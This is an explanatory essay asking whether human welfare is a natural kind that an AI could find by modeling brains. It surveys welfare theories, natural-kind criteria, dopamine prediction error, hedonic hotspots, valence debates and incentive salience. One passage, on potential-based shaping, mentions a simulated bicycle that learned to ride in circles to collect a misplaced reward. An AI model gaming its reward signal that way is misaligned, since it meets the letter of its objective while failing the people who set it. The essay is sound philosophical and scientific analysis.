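# Is human welfare a natural kind that an AI could find by modeling brains?

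## The question and the concepts it needs

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and people have long disagreed about what it consists of. The case of a smoker shows why. She has smoked a pack a day for twenty years. When she sees the packet on the kitchen table, she craves a cigarette so strongly that she can think about little else, yet she barely enjoys smoking it. When she is calm, she says she wishes she had never started and means to quit. What is good for her when the packet is in front of her?

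If welfare is getting what one desires, whether the cigarette is good for the smoker depends on which of her desires counts, and her strongest is to smoke. If welfare is pleasure, the cigarette's benefit is a few minutes of faint enjoyment and some relief from the discomfort of going without. If welfare is health, competence, purpose and relationships, she should not smoke, even if abstaining makes her evening miserable.

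The psychologist Kent Berridge calls the pull of a reward "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from liking, the pleasure of having the reward. Both differ from a considered desire, such as a smoker's wish to quit. If these are separate things in the brain, welfare might be something in the brain too, and a machine that modeled people well enough might find it. Some parts of this idea are much more plausible than others.

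### Three families of welfare theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into desire theories, hedonism and objective-list theories. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) traces this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). All three kinds of theory concern what is good for someone in itself, unlike money, which is good only for what it buys.

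On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The best reason to believe this comes from Peter Railton, who argued that whatever is good for a person must be something she could find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) puts this first among its arguments for the view. It seems odd to say that we have benefited someone by giving her things that will never appeal to her. Economists had a more practical reason, since they could observe what people choose but could not directly observe pleasure or easily compare it between people.

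Choices are a poor guide to desire, though. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

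Parfit's own objection is more fundamental. Suppose someone offers you an injection of a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The drug will always be free and available, so you will satisfy this desire every day for the rest of your life. If each satisfied desire adds to your welfare, you should accept, but hardly anyone would. Desire theorists can respond by counting only the desires a person wants to have, but this seems to leave animals and unreflective people with no welfare at all. They can also give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, but some people never form such desires. Heathwood suggests counting what a person finds truly appealing and ignoring what she is merely disposed to pursue. He links this distinction to Berridge and treats "wanting" as a mere disposition, which doesn't count toward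 welfare.

That repair seems right for the smoker, since it excludes her craving and still counts her wish to quit. But it makes the theory depend on a distinction between two sorts of desire, and whether the mind contains that distinction is partly a question for neuroscientists.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Their best argument is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person except to the extent that she enjoys it. The standard reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and unaware of it. Most people who refuse to plug in seem to care about more than how their life feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* fairly warns against treating this as a quick refutation. A hedonist can answer that people get more pleasure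 from novels and friendships when they believe these matter for their own sake, so hedonism itself would lead us to expect the intuition against the machine.

Another worry about hedonism, more relevant to brain research, is that the pleasures of eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't obviously share any one feeling. Perhaps all that pleasures have in common is that people want them to continue, which would bring hedonism closer to a desire theory. Or they may share an ingredient that introspection misses.

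Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. The best argument for this view is that people desire things because they think them worthwhile, rather than the reverse. For example, people want to write a great novel because they think it would be worth writing. The obvious objection is that the view is elitist, since it implies that something could be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid view, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or desires them.

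Flourishing, meaning welfare that is more than pleasure or satisfied desire, belongs to this family. The psychologist Martin Seligman's version includes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, say that items belong on such a list because they develop human nature. Biology is relevant to that explanation, since what human nature is like is at least partly an empirical matter. An objective-list theorist can instead hold that each item is good in its own way, with no further explanation.

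### Natural kinds and property clusters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and does not depend on the interests of whoever is doing the sorting. Iron is a clear example. Every iron atom has 26 protons, and no element falls between iron and its neighbors in the periodic table, manganese and cobalt. Because all iron atoms have the same number of protons, a chemist who has magnetized a few samples of iron can conclude that the rest will magnetize too. Culinary vegetables, by contrast, have little in common besides their use in cooking.

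Depression and anxiety overlap so much that they may not be separate natural kinds, as de Canson (2026) points out in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*. If they aren't, people diagnosed with either would be just as ill, but the current names wouldn't match the real disorders. Something similar might be true of "happiness" or "well-being", which are old words that nobody chose with the brain in mind.

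If every natural kind had to be as uniform as iron, horses would not qualify either. Some horses have fewer than four legs, some have more than three gaits, and no single feature makes an animal a horse. Around 1990 the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard to accommodate such cases. He argued that a kind can be a property cluster, a set of features that typically occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For horses the mechanism is largely descent, since they inherit these features together from other horses. De Canson's main example is multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells strip the insulation from nerve fibers. This process accounts for the loss of vision, the lesions on a brain scan, the response to immune-suppressing drugs, and the gradual worsening. A patient can lack one or two of these features and still have the disease.

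Psychology is unlikely to offer anything tidier than this, so Boyd's standard is the sensible one to apply to "wanting", liking and flourishing. It suggests four tests:

1. Separation: can an intervention change one candidate and leave another as it was?
2. Mechanism: does something identifiable hold the features of the candidate together?
3. Carry-over: do findings from known cases turn out to be true of new ones?
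4. Breadth: does the grouping survive a change of reward (food, drugs, money, company) and a change of species?

A positive result on separation is a dissociation, and the usual rule is to split the kind when one is found. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, illustrate the rule with psychiatry. If schizophrenia proved to have two kinds of mechanism, psychiatrists should recognize two disorders. They should also recognize a single disorder if major and minor depression proved to share one kind of mechanism. Mineralogists split jade because the name covers two different minerals.

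The rule has limits, however. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, disputes the common assumption in neuroscience that a dissociation always obliges researchers to split the kind. For example, a mechanic can disable a car's brakes and leave the engine running, but the brakes and engine are still parts of one car. Similarly, if "wanting" and liking can occur separately, they are two processes and neither can stand in for the other, but the dissociation can't show whether both are parts of some larger thing.

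A subtler problem with the mechanism test is that mechanisms have no clearly marked boundaries. For example, it's unclear whether the mechanism of enjoying a meal includes the taste receptors on the tongue, or how much detail its description should contain. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that such questions can't be settled without some reliance on convention. Causes and effects also don't always match one to one. Several routes of infection lead to the same disease for HIV, while late-stage syphilis can take quite different forms in different patients. Matthew Slater has tried to avoid the difficulty by dropping mechanisms and asking only whether a cluster is stable enough to support predictions. Onishi and Serpico think this leaves out too much, because scientists do rely on underlying processes when they generalize. They conclude that human interests will be part of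 any satisfactory account of natural kinds.

This is a problem for the hope that categories are fixed by nature alone, but a smaller one than it might seem. A psychiatrist who wants to treat people and a geneticist who wants to trace inheritance may pick out different mechanisms in the same patients, but what those mechanisms do doesn't depend on either researcher's aims.

Carry-over is the most useful of the four tests in practice, because it is the reason people want natural kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "water" and "dog" with "round and green things". What we learn about one dog's digestion is probably true of most dogs, but we can't infer from one edible round green thing that the next is edible, since it may be a marble.

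Breadth matters because a division that appeared only in rats tasting sugar would be a fact only about rats and sugar. If the division is missing in another species, the result needs careful interpretation, because the same mental state might depend on different biological mechanisms in different creatures. Philosophers imagine a Martian that writhes and groans when injured but has nothing resembling a human nervous system, and many of them would say it is in pain. So if an octopus lacked the relevant human circuits, pleasure defined as a circuit would fail the test of breadth, but pleasure defined by what it does for the animal might still pass.

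### Reward, value and prediction error

Much of the brain evidence is described in terms from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The theory gives ordinary words narrow meanings. Reward is a numerical score for what has just happened. Value is a forecast of the agent's reward from its present situation onward. As Sotala explains, a situation has high value if the agent can reliably get from it to rewarding ones, so a situation that contains no reward can still have high value.

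Prediction error is the gap between what the agent expected and what it got, or what it has newly come to expect. In the version that neuroscientists use most, the formula is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where δ (delta) is the prediction error, r is the reward received at this step, V(now) is the value of the present situation and V(next) the value of the one that follows. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. After each step the learner shifts V(now) by a fraction of δ, a rule written out in *Reward Bases*, a modeling study of learning with several types of reward.

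In this example, the smoker comes across a packet at unpredictable moments and immediately has a cigarette, which gives a reward of 10. The smoker expects no reward after that, and γ is 0.9.

- Her first cigarette, with no expectation: δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10.
- Years later, the packet comes into view: δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.
- The cigarette that follows, now fully expected: δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0.

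The learning between the first line and the second is gradual. If the fraction is one tenth, the first cigarette raises the value of having a packet in view from 0 to 1, the second raises it to 1.9, and later ones bring it gradually closer to 10. By then the error occurs at the sight of the packet instead of at the cigarette. If the packet turns out to be empty, the error is −10.

In the last line of the example, r is still 10, so the cigarette is as enjoyable as before but no longer a surprise. Prediction error measures how wrong the forecast was, so it can be zero even at the best moment of the day.

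Certain midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire in a pattern very similar to δ. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the idea that dopamine carries this signal one of the most influential in neuroscience, though not without controversy. The neurons also match δ when a reward comes at an unexpected time. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a reward that comes earlier than predicted excites them, while a late one produces a dip in firing when it was due and a burst when it arrives.

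No quantity in the formula is defined as welfare, or even as pleasure. Reward is whatever the learner's reward function scores highly. Sotala, drawing on work by Satinder Singh and colleagues, gives a reason to expect that function to be a poor match for a good life. Natural selection favors animals whose rewards led their ancestors to survive and leave offspring. Sugar and status are rewarding for that reason, whether or not they make anyone's life go well.

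### Three questions in one

Whether an AI could find human welfare by modeling brains is three questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others.

Perhaps liking passes all four tests and flourishing fails them, or flourishing is itself a property cluster, or no candidate for welfare passes. Even if none does, it would not follow that nothing is good for anybody. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks success in one's rational aims and good personal relations both make a life better, but doubts that any theory will explain what unifies them. If he is right, lives can go well or badly without there being a natural kind to discover.

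Some researchers expect different learners to arrive at the same useful summaries of the world, which they call natural abstractions. If welfare is a natural kind, it is a good candidate for one, but a model trained only to predict people might still not represent it. If a smoker buys a pack a day whether or not she enjoys it, representing her enjoyment would do little to help a model predict her purchases. A model trained on what people write and buy also has to represent categories that aren't natural kinds, such as culinary vegetables and jade, because people use them. Finding a concept inside the model is therefore weak evidence that the concept picks out a natural kind.

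If an AI found welfare by modeling brains, would anyone know that it was welfare? More data helps less with this question than with the others. A disagreement about valence, the positive or negative character of an affective state, shows the difficulty. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that valence is a single natural kind, and that a pleasant feeling represents its object as good. *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, a blog post on building AI that shares human values, accepts that valence is a natural kind but argues that the brain builds people's values out of valence signals. The two accounts share much of the neuroscience but differ on whether feelings represent value or values are made from feelings.

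Suppose researchers found that a quantity inside a model tracked liking almost perfectly. A hedonist would say they had found welfare, while a perfectionist would say they had found one ingredient of it, and perhaps not a very important one. To choose between these views, the researchers would need a welfare criterion, a standard for saying that one outcome is better for a person than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every theory of welfare ultimately rests on reflective judgment, including those that draw on empirical evidence. The researchers could use brain data to learn how little the smoker enjoys her cigarette, but they would need some other way to decide how much that should count against her craving or her wish to quit.

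## How the brain produces pleasure, and whether pleasure is one thing

Researchers who want to learn from a smoker's brain how little she enjoys her cigarette need a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on what she tells them. The best one so far is how the face and body react to a taste. On their first day of life, babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and make a face of disgust at something bitter. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes similar reactions in apes, monkeys, rats and mice. A rat sticks out its tongue in a steady rhythm and licks the sides of its mouth when it tastes sugar, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter.

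### Measuring pleasure without words

To measure these reactions, Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, delivered one milliliter of weak sugar solution through a thin tube into each rat's mouth over a minute, while a camera filmed the rat from below in a mirror. Observers then went through the film frame by frame, counting tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking, and gapes, head shakes, face washes and chin rubs as disgust. A scoring rule kept common movements from outweighing rare ones. Because the tube delivers the sugar directly, the rat doesn't have to approach it or work for it, so the score reflects how the rat responds to the taste rather than how hard it would try to get more.

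The faces change with an animal's hunger and past experience, so they are not mere reflexes like a knee jerk. The same sugar produces different reactions in a hungry animal and a full one, and learned aversions and small doses of drugs in the forebrain also change the reactions. The circuits that move the tongue and jaw are in the brainstem, which can produce the movements by itself. Even babies born without most of their forebrain make rudimentary versions of the faces, according to *Can they Feel?*, a paper on patients who may be conscious but cannot respond. But the forebrain controls how strongly a given taste triggers the movements.

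It is harder to show that the animal feels anything. Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction that an observer can measure, and they think conscious pleasure may need further brain mechanisms. Even in people, images shown too briefly to notice can produce a positive reaction and change what they do next, without any feeling they can report.

Reports of pleasure are also imperfect. Two people may rate the same experience differently because one has been through childbirth or a serious injury and has a wider scale in mind. Facial reactions and feelings usually occur together, so a change in the reactions is decent evidence of a change in pleasure. A hedonist who thinks only felt pleasure matters will still want more evidence than a rat's tongue movements. Below, "liking reactions" means the movements that observers count.

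### Hedonic hotspots

If a drug at one small site in the brain makes the same sugar produce more liking reactions, researchers call the site a hedonic hotspot. The best studied is in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain. It takes up about one cubic millimeter of a rat's brain, in the upper front quarter of a region called the medial shell. Researchers found it by injecting DAMGO, a drug that acts on the same receptors as morphine, at many points across the shell. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* gives the results:

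- In the hotspot, the drug tripled the number of liking reactions to sugar.
- In a "coldspot" of similar size toward the back of the shell, it reduced them.
- Elsewhere in the shell it had no effect on them.
- At every site, the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual.

In the coldspot, the same drug made rats eat much more, even though they apparently found sugar less pleasant. This is hard to explain if eating more simply reflects enjoying food more.

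The hotspot doesn't depend on one type of opioid receptor. *Opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell* (Castro and Berridge, 2014) mapped the effects of drugs for the three main types and found the hotspot and coldspot in much the same places for all three. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* reports that anandamide, a substance made by the brain that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, raised liking reactions in the hotspot to 128% of their normal level on average. The effect disappeared when researchers mixed in naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. Naloxone alone, at the same dose, changed nothing. Anandamide therefore seems to work through opioid signaling, which is useful evidence that it and opioid drugs increase liking by a common mechanism.

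A second hotspot is in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens. *Can they Feel?* describes it as the only hotspot whose destruction abolishes normal sensory pleasure in rodents, and people with damage to the ventral pallidum have reported little or no ability to feel pleasure. Damage to the accumbens has little effect on liking, so a site can increase pleasure without being necessary for it.

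*Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula* (2017) partly settled whether the cortex also helps to produce pleasure or only registers pleasure produced elsewhere. Drug injections at one site in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, and one in the insula, a fold at the side of the brain, increased rats' liking reactions to sugar. Injections at a third cortical site reduced them. Researchers have since doubled the number of liking reactions by stimulating the two hotspots with light, so the effect doesn't depend on the drugs.

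Murata and Berridge found the most recent hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region near the accumbens that receives signals about smell. DAMGO injected into its inner side raised liking reactions to 173% of their level after a dummy injection. Orexin, a brain chemical involved in appetite, raised them to 183%, and muscimol, which quiets neurons, raised them to 198%. On the outer side, none of the three increased liking reactions, and DAMGO reduced them to 61%. No liking reactions appeared before the sugar arrived, even when the drug strongly increased them afterwards, so the hotspots seem to amplify pleasure that a taste has already begun to produce.

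There is better evidence that the hotspots exist than that they work as a single system. Earlier experiments found that stimulating the accumbens hotspot activates the one in the ventral pallidum, and vice versa, although the two have no direct connection. The olfactory tubercle gives weaker support. After injections there, Murata and Berridge found more active neurons in the pallidal and orbitofrontal hotspots, but neither increase stayed statistically significant once they corrected for having examined 22 regions. They found no reliable increase in the accumbens hotspot. With only six rats in each group, the study could easily have missed real increases.

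### Carruthers's case for a single kind

All of this concerns sugar. The pleasures of a friend's company or a string quartet feel nothing like the taste of sugar, or like each other. Peter Carruthers nevertheless thinks that they have an ingredient in common, which is valence. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, argues that the same natural kind occurs in bodily pleasures and pains, emotions, moods and desires alike. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* introduces the idea with a joke about someone who gets the same pleasure from smelling flowers as from orgasm, and who must either have a remarkable florist or a disappointing sex life. It then gives Carruthers's three reasons for thinking that the joke misses something:

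1. One brain network underlies valence of every sort.
2. The same interventions change different sorts of affective state. Paracetamol is an example.
3. People can weigh very different goods against each other, which suggests that the brain puts them on a common scale.

Brain imaging gives the first of these reasons some support. Berridge and Kringelbach report very similar patterns of activity for food, sex, drugs, friends, music and art, but stress that imaging shows only correlation. A region that is active during a pleasure may be involved in producing it, remembering it or paying attention to it. Researchers can narrow this down by keeping the food the same and changing how hungry the person is, so that only the pleasure varies. Activity in a middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex follows this change in pleasure better than activity in most regions does, while activity in the part nearest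 the brain's midline doesn't fall when a reward loses its appeal.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) compares valence to the sense of approximate number. You can see that one flock has more birds than another without counting, and a bird with no concept of number can do something similar. In the same way, he argues, a pleasant experience represents its object as good to some degree, without requiring the concept of goodness. Goodness here is adaptive value, roughly what helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. Because pleasure carries information about adaptive value, animals that use it to choose, learn and direct their attention tend to do well.

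Valence can also be unconscious, as with the signals that sugar and fat trigger from the gut to the brain. *Pleasure and Desire* uses the theory to argue against the suggestion that pleasures are just experiences we want to continue. People are often pleased to finish a tedious job, but few want the finishing to continue or another such job to begin.

The main rival theory is that valence is a kind of command, "more of this" or "less of this". Carruthers objects that commands ought to involve the brain's regions for planning action, whereas signals of valence appear mostly elsewhere. He adds that people stare at gruesome accidents, which would be odd if their horror were a command to have less of the experience. But Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, argue that the best theories of how mental states get their content support the command view. Which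 theory is right makes little difference to whether pleasure is one kind, because both are accounts of valence in general.

It matters more for welfare. If pleasure represents adaptive value, Sotala's point about evolved rewards applies to it too, and a pleasure can represent that value accurately and still be no guide to whether someone's life is going well.

Carruthers's first reason is also in tension with his later claim, in *On Valence*, that the networks for positive and negative valence are largely distinct. He says the ventral striatum (which includes the accumbens) is prominent in the positive network and the amygdala in the negative one. He therefore prefers to speak of a common scale instead of a common currency. If he is right, valence depends on at least two networks whose outputs the brain can compare, not on a single one. Pleasure might still be one kind and displeasure another,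 but that is a weaker claim than his original one.

### The dispute over a common currency

Carruthers's third reason has been the most strongly disputed. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not normally represent value on a common scale. They define value as a single number for what an item is worth, which applies to any good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they must, but claim that people mostly choose without them.

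One argument is that other methods of choosing would work. Someone choosing a flat can compare the rents, stop if one is clearly lower, and otherwise compare the neighborhoods. Experiments in which people uncover information piece by piece suggest that they often compare all the options on one feature before looking at the next. A learner can also acquire habits of choice directly. Suppose four actions produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A standard learning program may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions. It always picks one of the best, but nobody could tell from those strengths that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

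People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, volunteers learned which of two options paid out more often, and separately which of two others lost them money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the paying options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the one that lost them money. That choice makes sense if they had learned only which option to pick in each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

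Recordings from neurons are also less clear than they first appear. In an early study of monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These neurons seem to track which reward the monkey prefers more than how much each reward is worth. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons represent value. If they do, two offers of 0.1 milliliters of juice, presented together for the first time, should produce about the same response as a single offer of 0.2 milliliters. They knew of no one who had tried this test.

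Some evidence does support a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, though skeptical of the idea, describes activity near the front of the brain that tracks the rate at which a person will trade money for a look at an attractive face. Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) conclude in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region helps weigh options. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from silencing the part nearest the midline. Miller, Botvinick and Brody report a third result, from rats, in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*.

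If Hayden and Niv are right, that would do only limited damage to the idea that pleasure is a natural kind, because they note that their definition of value covers only "wanting" and leaves out liking. Carruthers would lose an argument based on choice, but valence would still have its roles in learning and attention.

The conference paper *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026) argues that philosophers have conflated two kinds, the pleasant or unpleasant character of experiences and an abstract value that people use to compare options. Most of the brain responses that accompany a pleasant or unpleasant taste do not occur with a pleasant or unpleasant sight. Even within vision, the responses to pleasant faces and pleasant words differ.

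Separating valence from value seems right. It is less clear that pleasure should be divided into a kind for each sense. Even if most of the responses to taste and sight differ, some are common to both. Parts that can work separately may also belong to one larger thing, as Craver's example of the car showed. Berridge and Kringelbach knew of the taste-and-sight result and still judged the overlap between pleasures to be massive, though they cautioned that imaging may be too coarse to reveal small circuits for particular rewards.

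Art is a harder case because someone may like a harrowing film very much but find little of it pleasant. Tiihonen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2022), in *I know what i like when i see it*, studied first reactions to pictures and sounds and concluded that liking something, in the ordinary sense, differs from finding it pleasant. If "pleasure" covers both responses, it probably covers more than one thing.

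### Liking as an early estimate

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests why an animal would need liking in addition to "wanting". Food matters to an animal for its nutritional value, but the gut takes a long time to assess that. By then the animal has done many other things, and it's difficult to learn which of them led to the nutrition. A sweet taste is available at once and is usually a good sign of nutrition. Dayan proposes that liking is a first guess at what the food will turn out to be worth, which later signals from the gut can confirm or cancel.

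The mathematics comes from a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues devised for training software. Programmers often speed up learning by adding small rewards along the way, but this can go badly wrong. A simulated bicycle that earned extra reward for moving toward its goal learned to ride in small circles. Ng's solution was to give each situation a score, φ (phi), and to add only the change in the score:

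δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

This is the earlier formula for prediction error, without the discount and with one new term. A cyclist who rides in a circle ends with the same φ as at the start, so the additions sum to zero and circling adds no reward. This technique, called potential-based shaping, can make learning faster without changing what the learner eventually values.

Suppose a rat finds sweet, nutritious food at a feeding place, and digestion later brings a reward of 1. Let φ be 1 from the first taste until digestion and 0 at all other times, and let every V start at 0.

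- At the taste: δ = 0 + (1 − 0) + 0 − 0 = 1.
- At digestion: δ = 1 + (0 − 1) + 0 − 0 = 0.

The whole error occurs at the taste, so the rat begins to value the feeding place from its first meal. Without φ, the error would be 0 at the taste and 1 at digestion, and the feeding place would gain no value that day. If the food is artificially sweetened and has no nutritional value, the error is 1 at the taste and −1 when the gut detects no nutrients. With a learning fraction of one tenth, the value of the feeding place changes as follows.

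| Food | After 1 meal | After 10 meals | After 50 meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet and nutritious | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Nutritious, not sweet | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Sweet, not nutritious | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The empty sweet food is ahead of the nutritious bland one after ten meals and far behind it after fifty. Dayan got the same pattern in a simulation with three flavors. As far as he knew, nobody had run the experiment on animals.

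Researchers can separate taste from nutrition by letting a rat lick one liquid while a tube delivers a different one to its stomach. How much the rat goes on to consume depends largely on what reaches the stomach. Dayan describes liking as an early reward that the slower system must later offset.

The evidence supports Dayan's description of liking as "early" better than his description of it as "editable". Liking can change, as when someone gets sick after eating a chicken salad and can't face chicken for weeks. But when animals learn that a new flavor is nutritious, their liking for it changes only a little, while their "wanting" changes a lot. Much of the correction therefore seems to happen outside the liking system, leaving the original estimate roughly unchanged. Dayan also admits that the model needs φ to stay high until digestion is over, which would be difficult if the animal tastes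 several other things in the meantime.

With Aenne Brielmann, he has extended the idea to art. On their account, we like a picture if seeing it makes our senses better prepared for what we are likely to see next. Learning something new from a picture does this, and so does finding it easy to take in, which would explain why both novelty and familiarity can please. Liking is then the same kind of estimate for food and art, but an estimate of different things. They say much less about what "wanting" would be for a picture.

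If Dayan is right, pleasure evolved as a provisional estimate of something else, which is slightly awkward for a hedonist, who takes pleasure to be the goal of life. She can reply that where pleasure came from has no bearing on whether it is good to have, and that seems fair. But her reply also implies that the model, however successful, couldn't show that pleasure is welfare.

### Byrnes on hedonic tone

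Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a learning system, also separates pleasure from motivation, but he uses "valence" for the motivational side. A thought has positive valence, in his terms, if the person is inclined to keep it and act on it. He treats pleasure and displeasure, which he calls hedonic tone, as a separate signal. If you are cold, the thought of going upstairs for a sweater has positive valence even though the trip isn't pleasant. Carruthers uses "valence" for something closer to Byrnes's hedonic tone, so the two can seem to disagree when they are only using the word differently.

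In Byrnes's model, the brain learns from experience to guess the valence of each thought. Innate circuits produce hedonic tone, and the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the guess and the tone. During a massage, the tone dominates and the brain adjusts its guess to match, so the idea of a massage is attractive the next week. When someone is puzzling over a math problem, the guess dominates and the brain uses later guesses to correct earlier ones.

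Byrnes thinks innate circuits can help explain the pleasure of friendship as well as the pleasure of a drink of water, though people often object that they can't. He argues that an innate circuit can respond to what a person is thinking, including the thought that somebody likes her. When a reader asked how such a circuit could recognize an email from a close friend, he answered that many of the circuit's inputs are themselves learned. He admits that he doesn't know how most social instincts work in detail, and when he first published the model he gave about a 30% chance that he would soon think it was wrong in an important way.

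Byrnes and Dayan give pleasure nearly opposite roles. In Dayan's model, liking is a preliminary estimate of value that a later signal corrects, while in Byrnes's, hedonic tone is the correcting signal. Dayan's model implies that an artificial sweetener that stays delicious for years will eventually lose all its attraction. On the simplest reading of Byrnes's model, the sweetener should stay attractive as long as it keeps producing pleasure, though he could add the gut's signals to the inputs of his innate circuits and get a result like Dayan's. Testing this difference would be reason enough to run the experiment with three flavors.

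### Which tests liking passes

Liking passes the test of separation, at least for food. At most sites in the accumbens shell, the injections changed eating without changing liking reactions, and in the coldspot they changed the two in opposite directions. Experiments that deplete dopamine in rats, which belong with the evidence on "wanting", also support this conclusion.

Pleasure also mostly passes the test of having a shared mechanism. Several brain sites have similar effects and respond to similar drugs, and at least one of the non-opioid drugs acts through opioid signals. The evidence is weaker on whether the sites form one network or several that happen to be similar.

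Findings about pleasure have predicted other findings well, but only within a narrow range. Murata and Berridge chose three drugs that had increased liking in the accumbens, and all three also increased it in a region where nobody had tried them. A natural kind should make this sort of successful prediction possible. The loss of pleasure in people with damage to the ventral pallidum also fits what researchers had found in rodents. But these predictions go from one brain site to another, or from one mammal to another, and hardly at all from one reward to another.

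The same gap makes the test of breadth the least certain of the four. Liking reactions to taste appear in species from mice to humans, which is strong evidence of breadth among mammals. For money, company and music, brain imaging shows a large overlap, but there is very little evidence of cause. Part of the problem is the method, since sticking out one's tongue is a response to food and has no obvious counterpart for enjoying a conversation.

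## How incentive salience drives pursuit without pleasure

The coldspot results suggest that something other than pleasure can drive an animal to eat. Berridge thinks it is "wanting", which he also calls incentive salience. This concept combines two older ideas. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that the strength of this effect depends on the state of the body. For example, the smell of baking bread attracts a hungry person much more than someone who has just had lunch.

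In the smoker's case, the process has four steps:

1. She learns that the packet predicts a cigarette.
2. The state of her body sets a gain, which works like a volume control. Some hours without nicotine may turn it up.
3. When she sees the packet, dopamine signals from her midbrain turn the learned association into a pull, whose strength depends on the gain.
4. The packet captures her attention, and she reaches for it.

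The pull comes in bursts, when a cue is present or when she vividly imagines one. It also attaches to the cue itself. Rats will nibble a metal lever that appears before sugar does, even though they can't eat it and pressing it earns them nothing. Researchers treat this behavior as one of the best signs of "wanting".

Unlike "wanting", the smoker's wish to quit can last all day with no packet in sight, and she can give reasons for it. "Wanting" requires neither a reason nor any expectation of pleasure. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe the difference using four terms from the study of decisions. Remembered utility is how good a reward was in the past, predicted utility is how good a person expects it to be, and experienced utility is how good it turns out to be. Decision utility, which corresponds to "wanting", is how strongly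 she is driven to choose it. If decision utility rises far above predicted utility, she will pursue something that she doesn't expect to be worth having.

"Wanting" also differs from learning, which is only the first of the four steps. This distinction has been harder to establish than the previous one because what an animal has learned and what it "wants" usually change together.

### Rats without dopamine

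*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change rats' liking reactions to sugar. If dopamine produced pleasure, the drugs should have reduced those reactions. The results changed the mind of Berridge, who, like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, had thought that dopamine produced pleasure.

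The researchers then used a toxin to deplete the rats' dopamine. Some rats lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the accumbens and the dorsal striatum, the region above it. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still showed normal liking reactions when sugar solution ran into their mouths.

Two further results make it unlikely that the reactions had become empty reflexes. The rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and after training they gaped and shook their heads at it. Their enjoyment could also still increase, since they showed more liking reactions to another sweet taste after taking a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine is responsible neither for the pleasure of a reward nor for learning about that pleasure.

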